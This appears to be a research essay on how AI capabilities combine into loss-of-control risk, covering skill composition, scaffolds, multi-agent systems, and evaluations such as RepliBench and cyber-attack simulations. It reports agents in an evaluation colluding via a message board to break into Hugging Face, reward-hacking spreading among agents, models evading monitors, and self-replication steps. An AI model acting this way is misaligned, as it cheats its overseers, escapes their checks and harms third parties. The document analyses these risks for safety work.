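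Planning and reasoning may be hard to leave out of a model, but in the training experiments, improving one kind of planning or reasoning did not always improve others. Practice at one kind of planning could leave an agent worse at another, and better mathematical reasoning did little for legal reasoning. A developer may therefore be unable to build a capable model with no planning ability, yet be able to make it much better at planning software projects than political campaigns.

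Many of the capabilities that matter for loss of control depend on both general reasoning and specific knowledge. A system needs general reasoning to recognise when people are testing it, but it also benefits from having read about how researchers design such tests. Rathi and Radford propose filtering that material out of the training data, along with descriptions of how developers monitor their models. They expect their results to carry over, but they have not tried it. Such a filter would work best on a system that has little contact with the tests, because Richens and colleagues' theorem about world models suggests that a broadly competent agent would have to learn how the tests work even without reading about them.

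## How separate capabilities are joined into one working system

A company with a separate planner, code-writer and persuader has three ways to join them. It can train a single model to do all three jobs. It can build software around one model to supply what the model lacks, such as a memory or access to tools. Or it can keep the three systems separate and let them pass work to one another. Any of these approaches can fail even when every part works well by itself.

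### Inside one model

A model that has learned several skills must be able to apply more than one of them to the same input. If it can, it produces things that no single skill would, such as a persuasive letter that is also a sensible step in a longer plan.

Developers cannot train or test a model on every combination of skills. A hundred skills give 4,950 pairs, 161,700 sets of three and about 75 million sets of five. At one test a second, testing every set of three would take about 45 hours, and testing every set of five would take nearly two and a half years. Developers therefore depend on models to combine skills they have never practised together, and safety testers have to leave most combinations unchecked.

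In 2023, Yu, Kaur and colleagues introduced Skill-Mix, an early test of this ability. The test required a model to use several skills, such as metaphor, in a short text on a random topic. The skills were picked at random from a list of about a hundred. GPT-4 did reasonably well with five skills, while weaker models failed with fewer. There are so many sets of five that most of these requests probably had no close match in GPT-4's training data, so it must have combined skills in new ways. Stronger models managed larger combinations, which also fits the single-quantity view that combining skills improves with general ability.

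In that test, a model had learned the skills together, from the same body of text. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) examines skills that a model learns separately. The researchers left the model unchanged and trained short blocks of numbers to place in front of its input. Each block made the model perform one operation. One moved the first digit of a number to the end, turning 26647378 into 66473782. Another swapped neighbouring digits in pairs. With both blocks in front of the original number, the correct answer was 66747328, the result of moving the first digit and then swapping the pairs.

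The researchers tested four models on digits and three on editing simple records. No model averaged more than 7.6% accuracy when it had to apply two skills in one call (a single request to the model). The researchers then split the job into two calls, running the first skill in one and feeding its written result into the next with the second skill. Average accuracy rose to between 88.2% and 100%, so the models could perform both operations, but almost never in a single call.

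Training two skills side by side helped, though mainly with the exact blocks that had trained together. In two of the models, the median accuracy of such pairs was 98.0% and 95.3%. When the researchers replaced one block in each pair with another that performed the same operation and scored at least 90% alone, the medians fell to 12.7% and 0.5%. The blocks behaved as if they had adapted to their specific partners.

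These were toy tasks for small models, with at most 7 billion parameters, and the combinations did not always fail. The digit skills usually combined well with operations the model already knew and that had appeared beside them in training. When the researchers replaced the blocks with written instructions and worked examples, the largest model came within ten points of its two-call accuracy on 17 of 29 pairs of record edits. It still had trouble with all six pairs in which the order of the edits mattered.

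So skills that a model learns separately may not combine, even if each works. That is mildly reassuring about the risk of somebody assembling a dangerous model from separately trained add-ons. But the two-call result shows that the problem is easy to get around by having the model write down its intermediate result and then calling it again, which software can do automatically.

### Around one model

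A scaffold selects a model's input at each step, carries out the actions the model requests and stores the results. This lets a model that only produces text work through a task with hundreds of steps.

Results on the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 show how much this can add, because the same model has been tested in two set-ups. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules, guess what counts as winning and plan how to get there. Scores depend on how many moves a player needs compared with people. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard set-up and 100% in one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to figures quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

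The two set-ups differ in what they let the model remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard set-up carries forward only the notes a model chooses to keep. The adapted set-up also preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the history when it grows long. Two earlier models did better with similar changes.

| Model | Standard set-up | Set-up that preserves reasoning |
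|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |

The scores for GPT-5.6 Sol come from OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) and cover only the benchmark's public games. OpenAI's researchers investigated the model's poor results and found that the standard set-up discarded its private reasoning after every move. The model still had a record of its moves, but not the plans and insights behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the set-up also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products, one to keep the reasoning and one to summarise the history instead of cutting it. The score almost tripled, and the model wrote a sixth as much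 text.

Memory even helped more than careful reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the adapted set-up with reasoning effort set to "none". That is 34 points above its best score in the standard set-up, which it achieved at maximum reasoning effort.

None of this required any further training. Hendrycks and colleagues expected such substitutes for memory to fail on tasks that take days or weeks. A game is much shorter, and software supplied enough memory for it. But software could not make up for everything else. GPT-5.6 Sol did worse with both settings on than GPT-6 Astra did without them. The two models played different sets of games, but the gap is large.

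ARC Prize chose a plain set-up to make comparisons fair and models' shortcomings easy to see. OpenAI argues that a test should match the way people really use a model. OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores, but its argument is better for judging danger, because whoever uses a model will give it the best scaffold they can find. A plain set-up is better for finding out what the model contributes by itself.

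Comparing scores from the standard set-up with scores from the adapted one can be misleading. The table in ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and GPT-6 at 99.95% in the same column, which looks like a thirteenfold improvement in under two months. TNW, which had reported the comparison without a caveat, notes that the lower score came from the standard set-up and the higher one from the adapted one. In the standard set-up, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. That is still a very large gain, but more than a third of the apparent jump came from the scaffold.

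A scaffold fails when it hides or loses what the model needs, as the standard set-up did. It can also narrow an agent's abilities. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers usually write scaffolds with the working methods of one field in mind, which may make the agent less capable in others.

Joining capabilities in this way takes little effort, which is awkward for the component view. A developer might test a model, correctly find that it loses track of long tasks, and release it on that basis. A customer could then add a memory in an afternoon. Whoever runs the scaffold can remove the memory just as quickly, without retraining anything, but the developer who tested the model often doesn't run the scaffold and so can't do this.

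### Across many agents

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that general intelligence may first appear as patchwork AGI, a group of agents with different abilities working together. Drexler described a similar arrangement of many limited AI services in 2019. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report. Agent A divides up the work. Agent B searches for market news and company filings. Agent C, which is good at reading documents, extracts the revenue and income figures from the filings. Agent D, which can run code, calculates trends from those figures. Agent A writes up the results. Together, the agents can produce a financial analysis that none of them could produce alone.

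Agent A must know what a financial report should contain and which agent can supply each piece, and it must judge whether the pieces that come back make sense. A coordinator that could do this for any request would need to be fairly general itself. One of the strongest agents of late 2026 could probably do all four jobs alone, but Tomašev and colleagues expect people to divide work up anyway, because a specialised agent that is good enough for one job usually costs less than a leading model.

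Agents need a common way to exchange requests and results in order to work together. If each pair needed its own connection, 100 agents would need 4,950 connections. With a shared protocol (a standard message format), each agent only has to support that one format. Two such protocols are the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools and data, and Agent2Agent, which lets agents find one another and hand over tasks. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the spread of these standards may contribute as much to general capability as improvements in the agents' own skills. The network will remain sparse if connecting agents stays difficult, but if it becomes almost effortless, the network could grow faster than anyone can build safeguards for it.

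The change could come slowly, as agents accumulate skills, or suddenly, when somebody introduces a better coordinator. A new coordinator could quickly make a group of agents that had been harmless for months much more capable, even though none of the existing agents had changed. Tomašev and colleagues also think a coordinator may be unnecessary, since agents could borrow or buy skills from one another directly. The system could even include people, hired for narrow or physical tasks while the agents set the objectives.

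Such a system might have no launch date and no single owner, so people might not notice it. Tomašev and colleagues propose looking for groups of agents that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone, across a wide enough range of fields to count as general. Observers could track the hardest tasks that the best groups manage, and how often new partnerships produce new abilities. They could also map which agents exchange messages and look for a stable, busy cluster, which Tomašev and colleagues call an "intelligence core".

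The message map would be the easiest of these to draw, but a busy cluster might only be doing routine work such as processing invoices. The test of collective ability is more informative but much harder to apply. Showing that no member could do a task alone requires testing each one separately, and the ARC-AGI-3 scores show how much such a result depends on the set-up. However, messages between agents are easier to inspect than the workings of one large network, which is why Tomašev and colleagues think a patchwork might be easier to govern than a single general system.

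Adding agents can also make results worse. Kim, Gu and colleagues compared single agents with several kinds of team in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025). On financial analysis, which splits easily into separate pieces, a team with a coordinator did about 81% better than one agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the ones before, every kind of team did 39–70% worse than one agent. Agents in teams spent some of their effort on messaging each other instead of on the problem. Mistakes also spread, especially in teams where no one checked the members' work.

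Tomašev and colleagues' example is therefore close to the most favorable case for a patchwork. Gaining power over people would require long plans whose steps depend on one another, and the teams did badly on such plans. However, those teams were small and used mid-2020s models, and a much larger group of agents has since kept a joint project going for days.

### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

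On July 8, 2026, OpenAI began a cybersecurity evaluation that ran tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work in isolation. Some found a way to communicate and then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later let in investigators from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning.

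An unintended flaw in the benchmark made some agents' tasks impossible. While looking for ways to cheat, some of these agents noticed traces of other agents in a service they all used. One agent set up a message board there, and more than 50 agents joined it within a few hours. By July 13, about 1,200 had joined, and about 700 of those took part in the attack.

The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, and less to steal the answers. They had already found a way to produce the answers themselves, but assumed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get past this check, which, as METR understands it, OpenAI had never switched on. Working together had made the agents far more capable, but none of their messages corrected the mistaken assumption they shared.

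One agent became the main coordinator. It wrote in its reasoning that it should find a way to delegate and "not own everything". It sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, and many of those agents passed parts of the work on. In a random sample of 30 agents, METR found that nine had received work that originated with this coordinator. The agents also developed simple rules for who owned a task and when others should stop. Some risked their own scores by running experiments to get information for the others. METR concludes that the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone.

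This is one of the signs that Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for, but it appeared in only one field, so it falls well short of patchwork AGI. The four agents in their financial report example had different skills, whereas the agents on the message board were copies of a handful of models. They gained from one another's discoveries, from working in parallel, and from being able to sacrifice some members' scores. A group can therefore become more capable without any variety of skills, and the count of possible combinations leaves out this kind of gain.

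No one chose to connect these agents either. Their capabilities stayed the same, but they gained a new affordance, the means to communicate. A test of one isolated agent could have measured its hacking ability accurately without showing what 700 connected agents would do.

It is less clear how far the message board changed what the agents were inclined to do, rather than giving them a way to do it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. The 1,200 agents were therefore not a random sample, and may have been unusually easy to recruit. METR's evidence also has gaps. The investigators had more material than three people could read, so they relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable, and a small part of the activity was missing from their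 data.

### How cheating passes between agents

An experiment can separate the two explanations by randomly assigning what each agent sees. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 such experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests, one of which was faulty, so that correct code failed it. The agent could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or violate the instructions by writing code designed to pass the faulty test.

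When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that listed each member's previous code and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The 7% figure is less reliable than it looks. The instructions for teams included a sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When Vaid gave agents working alone the same sentence, 30 out of 68 cheated, compared with 4 out of 68 without it. With that sentence included, a single accepted cheat in the file still raised the rate from 44% to 96%.

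One agent could pass both permission and know-how to another here. The label suggests that the system tolerates cheating, which would change the second agent's propensity to cheat, and the file contains working code, which would change its capability. Vaid found evidence for both. When agents saw a cheat with no author or label, 12 out of 60 cheated, up from 4 out of 60, so an example alone has some effect. The label mattered more, since agents copied the same cheat far more often when the file marked it as accepted than when it marked it as rejected or gave no verdict.

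Cheating spread even when it was caught. Vaid added an AI reviewer that approved only one of 172 cheats. Agents could still see cheats in the file, nearly always marked as rejected, and 34% of those that saw one cheated anyway. Warnings from honest teammates worked better. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning reduced that to 12, and a second reduced it to 2. But once the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated even after a warning.

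Cheating also spread beyond small teams. Vaid built networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each, and let every agent see the code of six neighbours without any verdict on it. The share of cheats rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. The cheating stopped when the networks moved on to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a separate experiment, agents that had seen an accepted cheat were much more likely to cheat on a new problem within the same conversation, but most of that difference disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes. The habit seems to have existed mainly in the agents' working context, which an operator can wipe.

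One model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Working in a team therefore does not always lead a model to cheat, and a developer's choice of model could matter a great deal. However, Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, and cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

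Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem. A case from mathematics suggests that cheating can spread without either condition. According to tbreak's account of *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (2026), 100 research agents had solved 37 problems without cheating when one of them found a flaw in the automatic grader. The trick spread through their shared library, and the group used it to clear the remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents objected. They checked the fake proofs, warned the others and filed complaints, but they could not remove false proofs or block the agents that submitted them.

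## How the danger depends on the combination

The agents that broke into Hugging Face could hack, were willing to cheat and had found a way to exchange messages. If any one of these had been missing, the joint attack probably would not have happened. The component view holds that loss of control also depends on a combination of parts, but forecasting it requires a list of those parts and a rule for combining them.

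### Seven capabilities and no agreed threshold

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists seven capabilities relevant to loss of control and says there may be others.

| Capability | What a system with it does |
|---|---|
| Agentic capabilities | Makes and carries out plans, uses tools, delegates tasks and reaches goals despite obstacles |
| Deception | Causes others to hold false beliefs, for instance about its own aims or actions |
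| Theory of mind | Infers people's beliefs, motives and reasoning |
| Situational awareness | Uses information about itself and its circumstances, such as whether it is in a test |
| Oversight evasion | Gets round or disables monitoring |
| Persuasion | Convinces others to believe or do something |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Creates or maintains copies or variants of itself |

These definitions describe what a system visibly does, so some entries mix capability with propensity. A model that could deceive people but never did would not meet the definition of deception. The entries also overlap, because deceiving or persuading someone is hard without some idea of what they already believe.

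Experts disagree about which combination would suffice, and seven capabilities can form 120 combinations of two or more, even before considering how strong each capability must be. Bengio and colleagues add that capabilities may interact in ways researchers do not yet understand well. Even if experts agreed on thresholds, it would be difficult to tell when a system had crossed them.

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that loss of control would require a system to use several capabilities in sequence, over long periods and in the real world, and that existing systems could not do this. Part of that judgement was soon out of date, because the Hugging Face attack five months later lasted for days and involved real computers. The attack still fell far short of the costly or irreversible loss of control they had in mind.

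### Multiplying and adding

A strong part can make up for a missing one in a compensating combination, but not in an all-required one. For example, an AI system trying to set up a copy of itself on a computer its owners do not control might have to complete five steps. If it succeeds at each of the first four 90% of the time but at the last only 5% of the time, and the steps are independent, its chance of completing all five is 0.9⁴ × 0.05, or about 0.03. If it becomes as good at the last step as at the rest, that chance rises to about 0.59, while the average of the five success rates rises only from 0.73 to 0.9.

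The same two capabilities can be alternatives in one task and both be necessary in another. Suppose a step in a task requires a password, which the system could get by persuading an employee or by breaking into a computer. If persuasion works 90% of the time and breaking in works 5% of the time, the chance that at least one works is about 90%. If the system had to do both, its chance of success would be under 5%. A system that can complete a step in several ways is therefore harder to stop by withholding one capability.

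When a system is very weak at one step, tests of the whole task can hide how dangerous it would be if that step improved. Suppose the system's first four scores rise from 0.5 to 0.9 while the last stays at 0.05. Its chance of completing all five steps rises from 0.003 to 0.03, so it would nearly always fail a test of the whole task, both before and after. But raising the last score to 0.9 would have given the earlier system a chance of only about 0.06, while it would give the later one a chance of 0.59.

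The missing part may also be the easiest to supply. The scaffolds that gave models a better memory for ARC-AGI-3 required no further training, and propensity may be just as easy to change. In *SysAdmin*, seven leading models administered a Linux computer across a total of 2,800 tasks, while automated judges looked for actions beyond what each task needed. The corrected estimates of power-seeking ranged from zero to about 5%, depending on the model. To check that the judges would notice power-seeking, the researchers also explicitly prompted models to seek power, and the judges detected it every time. The low rates therefore describe how these models behaved without such a prompt, which a user could write in a minute.

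The number of capabilities a system has is a poor measure of its danger. The table compares four imaginary systems and counts a capability as present if its score is at least 0.8.

| System | Scores on the five parts | Parts present | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One weak part | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.05 | 4 | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Mediocre throughout | 0.5 on each | 0 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Just under the threshold | 0.79 on each | 0 | 0.79 | 0.31 |
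| Strong throughout | 0.9 on each | 5 | 0.90 | 0.59 |

The system with four parts present is no more likely to complete the task than the mediocre system, which has none. The system just under the threshold also has none, but it is about ten times as likely to succeed as either of the other two.

A count also depends on how finely the list is divided. If a researcher splits one capability into two and scores each at 0.9, the strong system has six parts instead of five, although it has not changed. Multiplying the scores has a similar weakness, because the extra score lowers the product from 0.59 to 0.53. The product is a meaningful probability only when the parts are steps that a system has to complete.

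### When all the parts rise together

Now suppose that all five scores rise together, as they would if one underlying ability drove them all.

| Score on every part | Product |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.08 |
| 0.7 | 0.17 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 |

The scores rise by the same amount at each step, but the product rises by 0.05 at the first step and by 0.26 at the last. The single-quantity view and the component view both predict this steep rise, so observing it would not show which is right.

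The rise gets steeper as the number of parts grows. With ten parts, the product rises from 0.001 to 0.35 over the same range. A system could therefore seem to become dangerous quite suddenly even if nothing special happened at any particular level of intelligence.

The forecasts differ if a developer can keep one capability low. If the fifth score stays at 0.05 while the other four rise from 0.5 to 0.9, the product never exceeds about 0.03. The strong general factor in benchmark scores suggests that AI capabilities have so far tended to rise together, as in the table, but those benchmarks mostly left out persuasion and other capabilities that matter for loss of control.

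The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published better evidence on persuasion in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. Researchers measured people's attitudes on political issues before and after conversations with various models. Larger models changed people's attitudes more, even among open models that had all received the same further training. This fits the single-quantity view. However, training a model specifically to persuade raised its persuasiveness more than making it larger did, and small open models trained this way could rival larger and more expensive ones.

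A model's persuasiveness therefore depends partly on its general capability and partly on special training. A developer can keep a model less persuasive by skipping that training, but anyone who can download the model may be able to add it later. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their statements less accurate.

### Where multiplying goes wrong

Multiplying success rates assumes that the steps are independent, and often they are not. If a company neglects security in general, an attacker who finds the first step easy will probably find the rest easy too. The product of five scores of 0.5 is about 0.03. If success at one step always came with success at the others, the chance of completing all five would be 0.5, about sixteen times higher.

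A very low score on one essential part is a more dependable safeguard than mediocre scores on every part. If a system can complete one necessary step only 5% of the time, it cannot complete the whole task more often than that, even when the steps are not independent. The component view's advice to withhold one essential part therefore still holds in that case, but mediocre scores on every part offer much less protection than the product of the scores suggests.

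This kind of independence is compatible with a general factor, because a general factor describes differences between models. Multiplying the success rates requires only that, for a given model, success at one step doesn't change the probability of success at the next step in the same attempt. In the table where all five scores rise together, the scores are perfectly correlated across models, but the steps within each attempt can still be independent.

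Repeated attempts also raise the chance of success. A system with a 5% chance at a step has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. If the system with one weak part can retry only that step, it completes the task about 42% of the time instead of 3%. This works only if failed attempts go unnoticed and have no consequences for the system. If people shut it down after its first failed attempt, the chance stays at 3%. The danger from a weak capability therefore depends partly on how well people monitor the system.

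One capability can also make up for the lack of another. A system that programs well can write a tool it lacks, and a persuasive system may get a person to do what it cannot do itself. A low score on the missing capability measures what the system can do without help, and may greatly understate what it can do in use.

Harm can arise even when no part is defective. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* applies a method from safety engineering that looks for hazards in components and in the connections between them. For example, one program might stop any process that uses too much memory, while another restarts any process that stops. Each does its job correctly, so scoring them separately would not reveal that together they could keep a hospital's booking system from running.

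### A danger score tested on 13 models

Most experiments test one worrying behaviour at a time. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, combined many such tests into one score and checked whether it predicted how models would behave in longer simulations. They drew on theories of human crime in which harmful conduct requires motivation, ability and weak control at the same time. Their score has three corresponding factors:

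- **Misaligned motive** is the pursuit of aims that people did not intend. It covers exploring beyond the assigned task, self-preservation, power-seeking, favouring AI over people, and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).
- **Harm-enabling capability** covers acting without supervision, hacking, and knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards.
- **Monitoring evasion** is the ability to continue despite oversight.

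Huang and colleagues measured 13 aspects of the three factors with 29 sets of tests, each scored from 0 to 1. They averaged the scores within each factor and multiplied the three averages. A model with an average of 0.5 on every factor would get 0.125.

A high result requires every factor, but within a factor, a high score on one component can make up for a low score on another. For instance, a model with 0.9 for knowledge of hazards, 0.8 for hacking and 0.1 for acting alone gets 0.6 for capability. A model with 0.6 on all three gets the same score, even though the first model could hardly do anything without help.

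Huang and colleagues tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and several versions of Alibaba's Qwen. The models' scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.17. This nearly threefold difference comes from fairly small differences in the factors, since a model with about 0.39 on each factor would score 0.06 and one with about 0.55 on each would score 0.17.

The simulations consisted of 400 test cases, 20 for each of 20 scenarios. Every scenario combined one aspect of each factor. In one, an agent had to train a program on a computer that was nearly out of memory and was also running another process. The agent failed the test if it shut down the other process without being caught by the monitor, an older OpenAI model called GPT-4.1.

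A model's overall score had a correlation of 0.84 with its average failure rate, so a straight-line prediction from the score would account for about 71% of the variation between models. Huang and colleagues also calculated a separate score for each scenario from the three aspects it involved. Across models and scenarios, these scores had a correlation of 0.57 with the failure rates, which would account for about 32% of the variation in individual results. The method was therefore much better at ranking models than at predicting which model would fail in which situation.

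Capability alone did not explain the ranking. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were about equally capable, but GPT-5.2 failed less often, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the third factor. Most models were good at recognising monitoring, but they varied widely in whether they acted on it. Two similarly capable models therefore differed in how easily they escaped control, which supports the component view.

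Other results show that the factors can rise together. Three of the Qwen models can either reason at length or answer directly. Reasoning raised their scores for misaligned motive by 18% to 33% and generally raised their capability as well. If a developer's choice raises two of the three factors by 25% each, the product rises by 56%. Someone who planned to make a model more capable without changing its motives might therefore increase the danger more than they expected.

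The correlation of 0.84 comes from only 13 models, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.54 to 0.95. Five of the models also belong to the Qwen family, which means they are not fully independent evidence.

A more serious problem is that the researchers built the scenarios from the same aspects that make up the score. A high correlation shows that short tests of those aspects predict behaviour in longer tasks that require them. It does not show that these are the right aspects, or that a model with a low score would be safe in a situation not designed around them.

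Some scenarios also pushed agents towards the harmful act. In one, the agent's instructions included keeping a hidden copy of a malicious file it was supposed to destroy. An agent that did so may have been following instructions rather than pursuing an aim of its own. GPT-4.1 was also the only monitor, and a stronger one might have caught more of the failures.

Huang and colleagues do not report comparing their score, which multiplies the factors, with one that adds them. When models' factors are all moderate, the two methods compare the models in almost the same way. Factors of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 have a product of 0.125, while 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 have a product of 0.12, and both sets average 0.5. The methods would disagree sharply only about a model with one factor near zero and the other two high. Huang and colleagues argue that such a model would remain controllable, but a strong correlation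 among more ordinary models does not test this.

Attempts to reduce the danger also do not settle whether the effects multiply or add. One Qwen model initially failed in 32% of cases. Training it against its worst motives lowered the rate to 25%, and telling the monitor which kinds of evasion to expect lowered it to 30%. Together, the two measures lowered it to 22%, which is close to both the rate expected if their effects multiplied (about 23.4%) and the rate expected if they added (23%).

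They did not try to lower capability because they believed current techniques cannot remove specific knowledge without making a model much less useful. That is a fair assessment for a finished model, but it is too pessimistic for new ones, since O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models lost little in other subjects.

The score also leaves out affordances, because all three factors are properties of the model. A model would get the same score whether it answered questions on a website or ran a power station.

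### Success at the steps and success at the task

Researchers can study more directly how capabilities combine by testing a model on separate steps and then on a whole task. AISI's RepliBench, introduced in 2025, tests models on the separate steps of self-replication, such as passing financial services' identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider.

According to AISI, the best model of early 2023 had a success rate below 5% on 11 of the benchmark's 20 evaluations. By summer 2025, two models had passed 60%. They did best at simplified versions of the early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled with installing themselves on new computers and keeping access to them.

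An average success rate of 60% across steps is a poor guide to the chance of completing the whole sequence. Four steps with success rates of 90%, 90%, 40% and 20% average 60%, but a system would complete all four only about 6% of the time if the steps were independent. These rates are invented, but they follow the pattern AISI found, in which systems did well on early steps and poorly on later ones. AISI cautions that real replication would also require a system to stay undetected throughout, and that success on simplified tasks does not guarantee success outside the laboratory. As of December 2025, it had no evidence of models trying to replicate without being told to.

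In cybersecurity, AISI has tested both separate skills and whole attacks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of expert-level tasks, each testing a specific skill in isolation. AISI also gave the model a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a person about 20 hours. The model completed 22 steps on average and finished the whole attack in three of ten attempts.

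If the steps had been independent and each as hard as an expert-level task, the model would have finished about once in 24,000 attempts. The steps were evidently easier, and the model could probably recover from some of its mistakes. Multiplying success rates from one set of tasks therefore does not reliably predict success at a different task, even when both involve similar skills.

To complete an attack of 32 independent steps 30% of the time, a system needs a success rate of about 96.3% at each step. To complete it 60% of the time, the system needs about 98.4%. That small improvement at each step doubles the number of completed attacks, but it would barely show up in a test of single steps.

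AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports a similar gap. A newer version of the same model completed all six of the longest separate tasks on every attempt, though each would take an expert at least eight hours. It finished the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 also succeeded at nearly all the longest separate tasks, but finished the attack in three of ten attempts. Only the full attack still distinguished the two models, because the separate tasks had become too easy.

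The newer version also finished a second simulated attack in three of ten attempts. The April version had never finished it because it got stuck partway through. The attack requires every capability in the combination, and an update to an existing model supplied the missing one in about a month.

These simulations had no active defenders, and setting off security alerts carried no penalty for the model. An attacker in a well-defended network also has to avoid detection, which the test did not require. AISI does not claim that the model could break into such a network.

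### Eight properties rated one at a time

Uuk and colleagues took eight properties from published accounts of how AI could escape control and rated the evidence for each one separately. Some of the 19 studies they reviewed covered several properties, so they had 25 pairs of study and property to rate.

Three raters judged each pair on whether the study measured what it was meant to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. They settled disagreements by majority vote. They classed a study as "speculative" if it failed badly on any of these three criteria, whatever it had found.

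| Property | Studies | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | 3 | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation (learning an unintended goal in training) | 1 | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | 2 | Speculative |
| Situational awareness | 6 | Weakly implausible |

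The rating for replication comes from two studies. Uuk and colleagues counted the original RepliBench study as evidence against the property, because models fell short on the steps it tested. They treated the other study, which tested fewer but more complete scenarios, as evidence in favour. Neither study showed a system replicating from start to finish under realistic conditions.

No study scored highly on whether its results would hold outside the laboratory, so the evidence is weak and should offer little reassurance. This may be unavoidable for the most dangerous properties, since responsible researchers cannot let a system escape to find out whether it can.

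The rating for situational awareness is the most debatable. It depends largely on whether a model that recognises a test really knows its own situation or has merely memorised similar tests. This distinction matters less for controlling models than for understanding them, because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will mislead its testers either way. More generous scoring changes the rating to "weakly plausible". The models that Huang and colleagues tested, most of them newer, averaged 0.71 out of 1 for situational awareness, though on different tests.

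Uuk and colleagues did not model the eight properties jointly, for two reasons. Published accounts describe the properties as necessary for loss of control but do not establish that all eight together would be sufficient, and there is no validated model of how they combine. Uuk and colleagues still describe the overall evidence for loss of control as "weakly plausible", which is a summary of the ratings rather than a calculation from them.

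That summary makes more sense if some properties can compensate for others than if all eight are required. If all eight are necessary, good evidence for seven cannot make up for evidence against the eighth, so the overall rating should be no higher than the rating for situational awareness, which is "weakly implausible". If some properties can stand in for others, the overall rating depends on which ones, and none of the 19 studies was designed to find that out.

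## Limiting which capabilities are combined

If loss of control requires several parts at once, people could prevent it by ensuring that no working system has all of them. Designers can leave out an essential part or keep the parts separate, and governments can restrict which systems developers may build, release and connect. Both approaches are difficult because the missing part is usually useful, so somebody will want to add it.

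### AI services instead of one agent

Drexler's 2019 report described how to reach general capability without building a general agent, through what he called comprehensive AI services. One service might translate, another design circuits and another write software, while others develop new services as people need them. Some services are agents, but each works on a limited task with limited time and resources. Drexler argued that together, these services could eventually match a superintelligent agent at everything people want done, leaving little reason to build one.

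The services can have broad knowledge. A good translation program needs knowledge of law, cooking and football, but it only translates. The services lack an open-ended goal and the ability to modify themselves while acting in the world. Drexler also proposed lowering a service's score whenever it uses resources or causes side effects. This gives a strong optimiser an incentive to finish using few resources and then stop, because acquiring extra computers for later would lower its score.

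Powerful services might still work together against people. Drexler thought designers could prevent this by giving the services different knowledge and roles. Some would propose solutions while others competed to find faults, and the critics would have no memory of earlier rounds. The agents that broke into Hugging Face met none of these conditions, since they were copies of a few models with a common aim and a shared message board.

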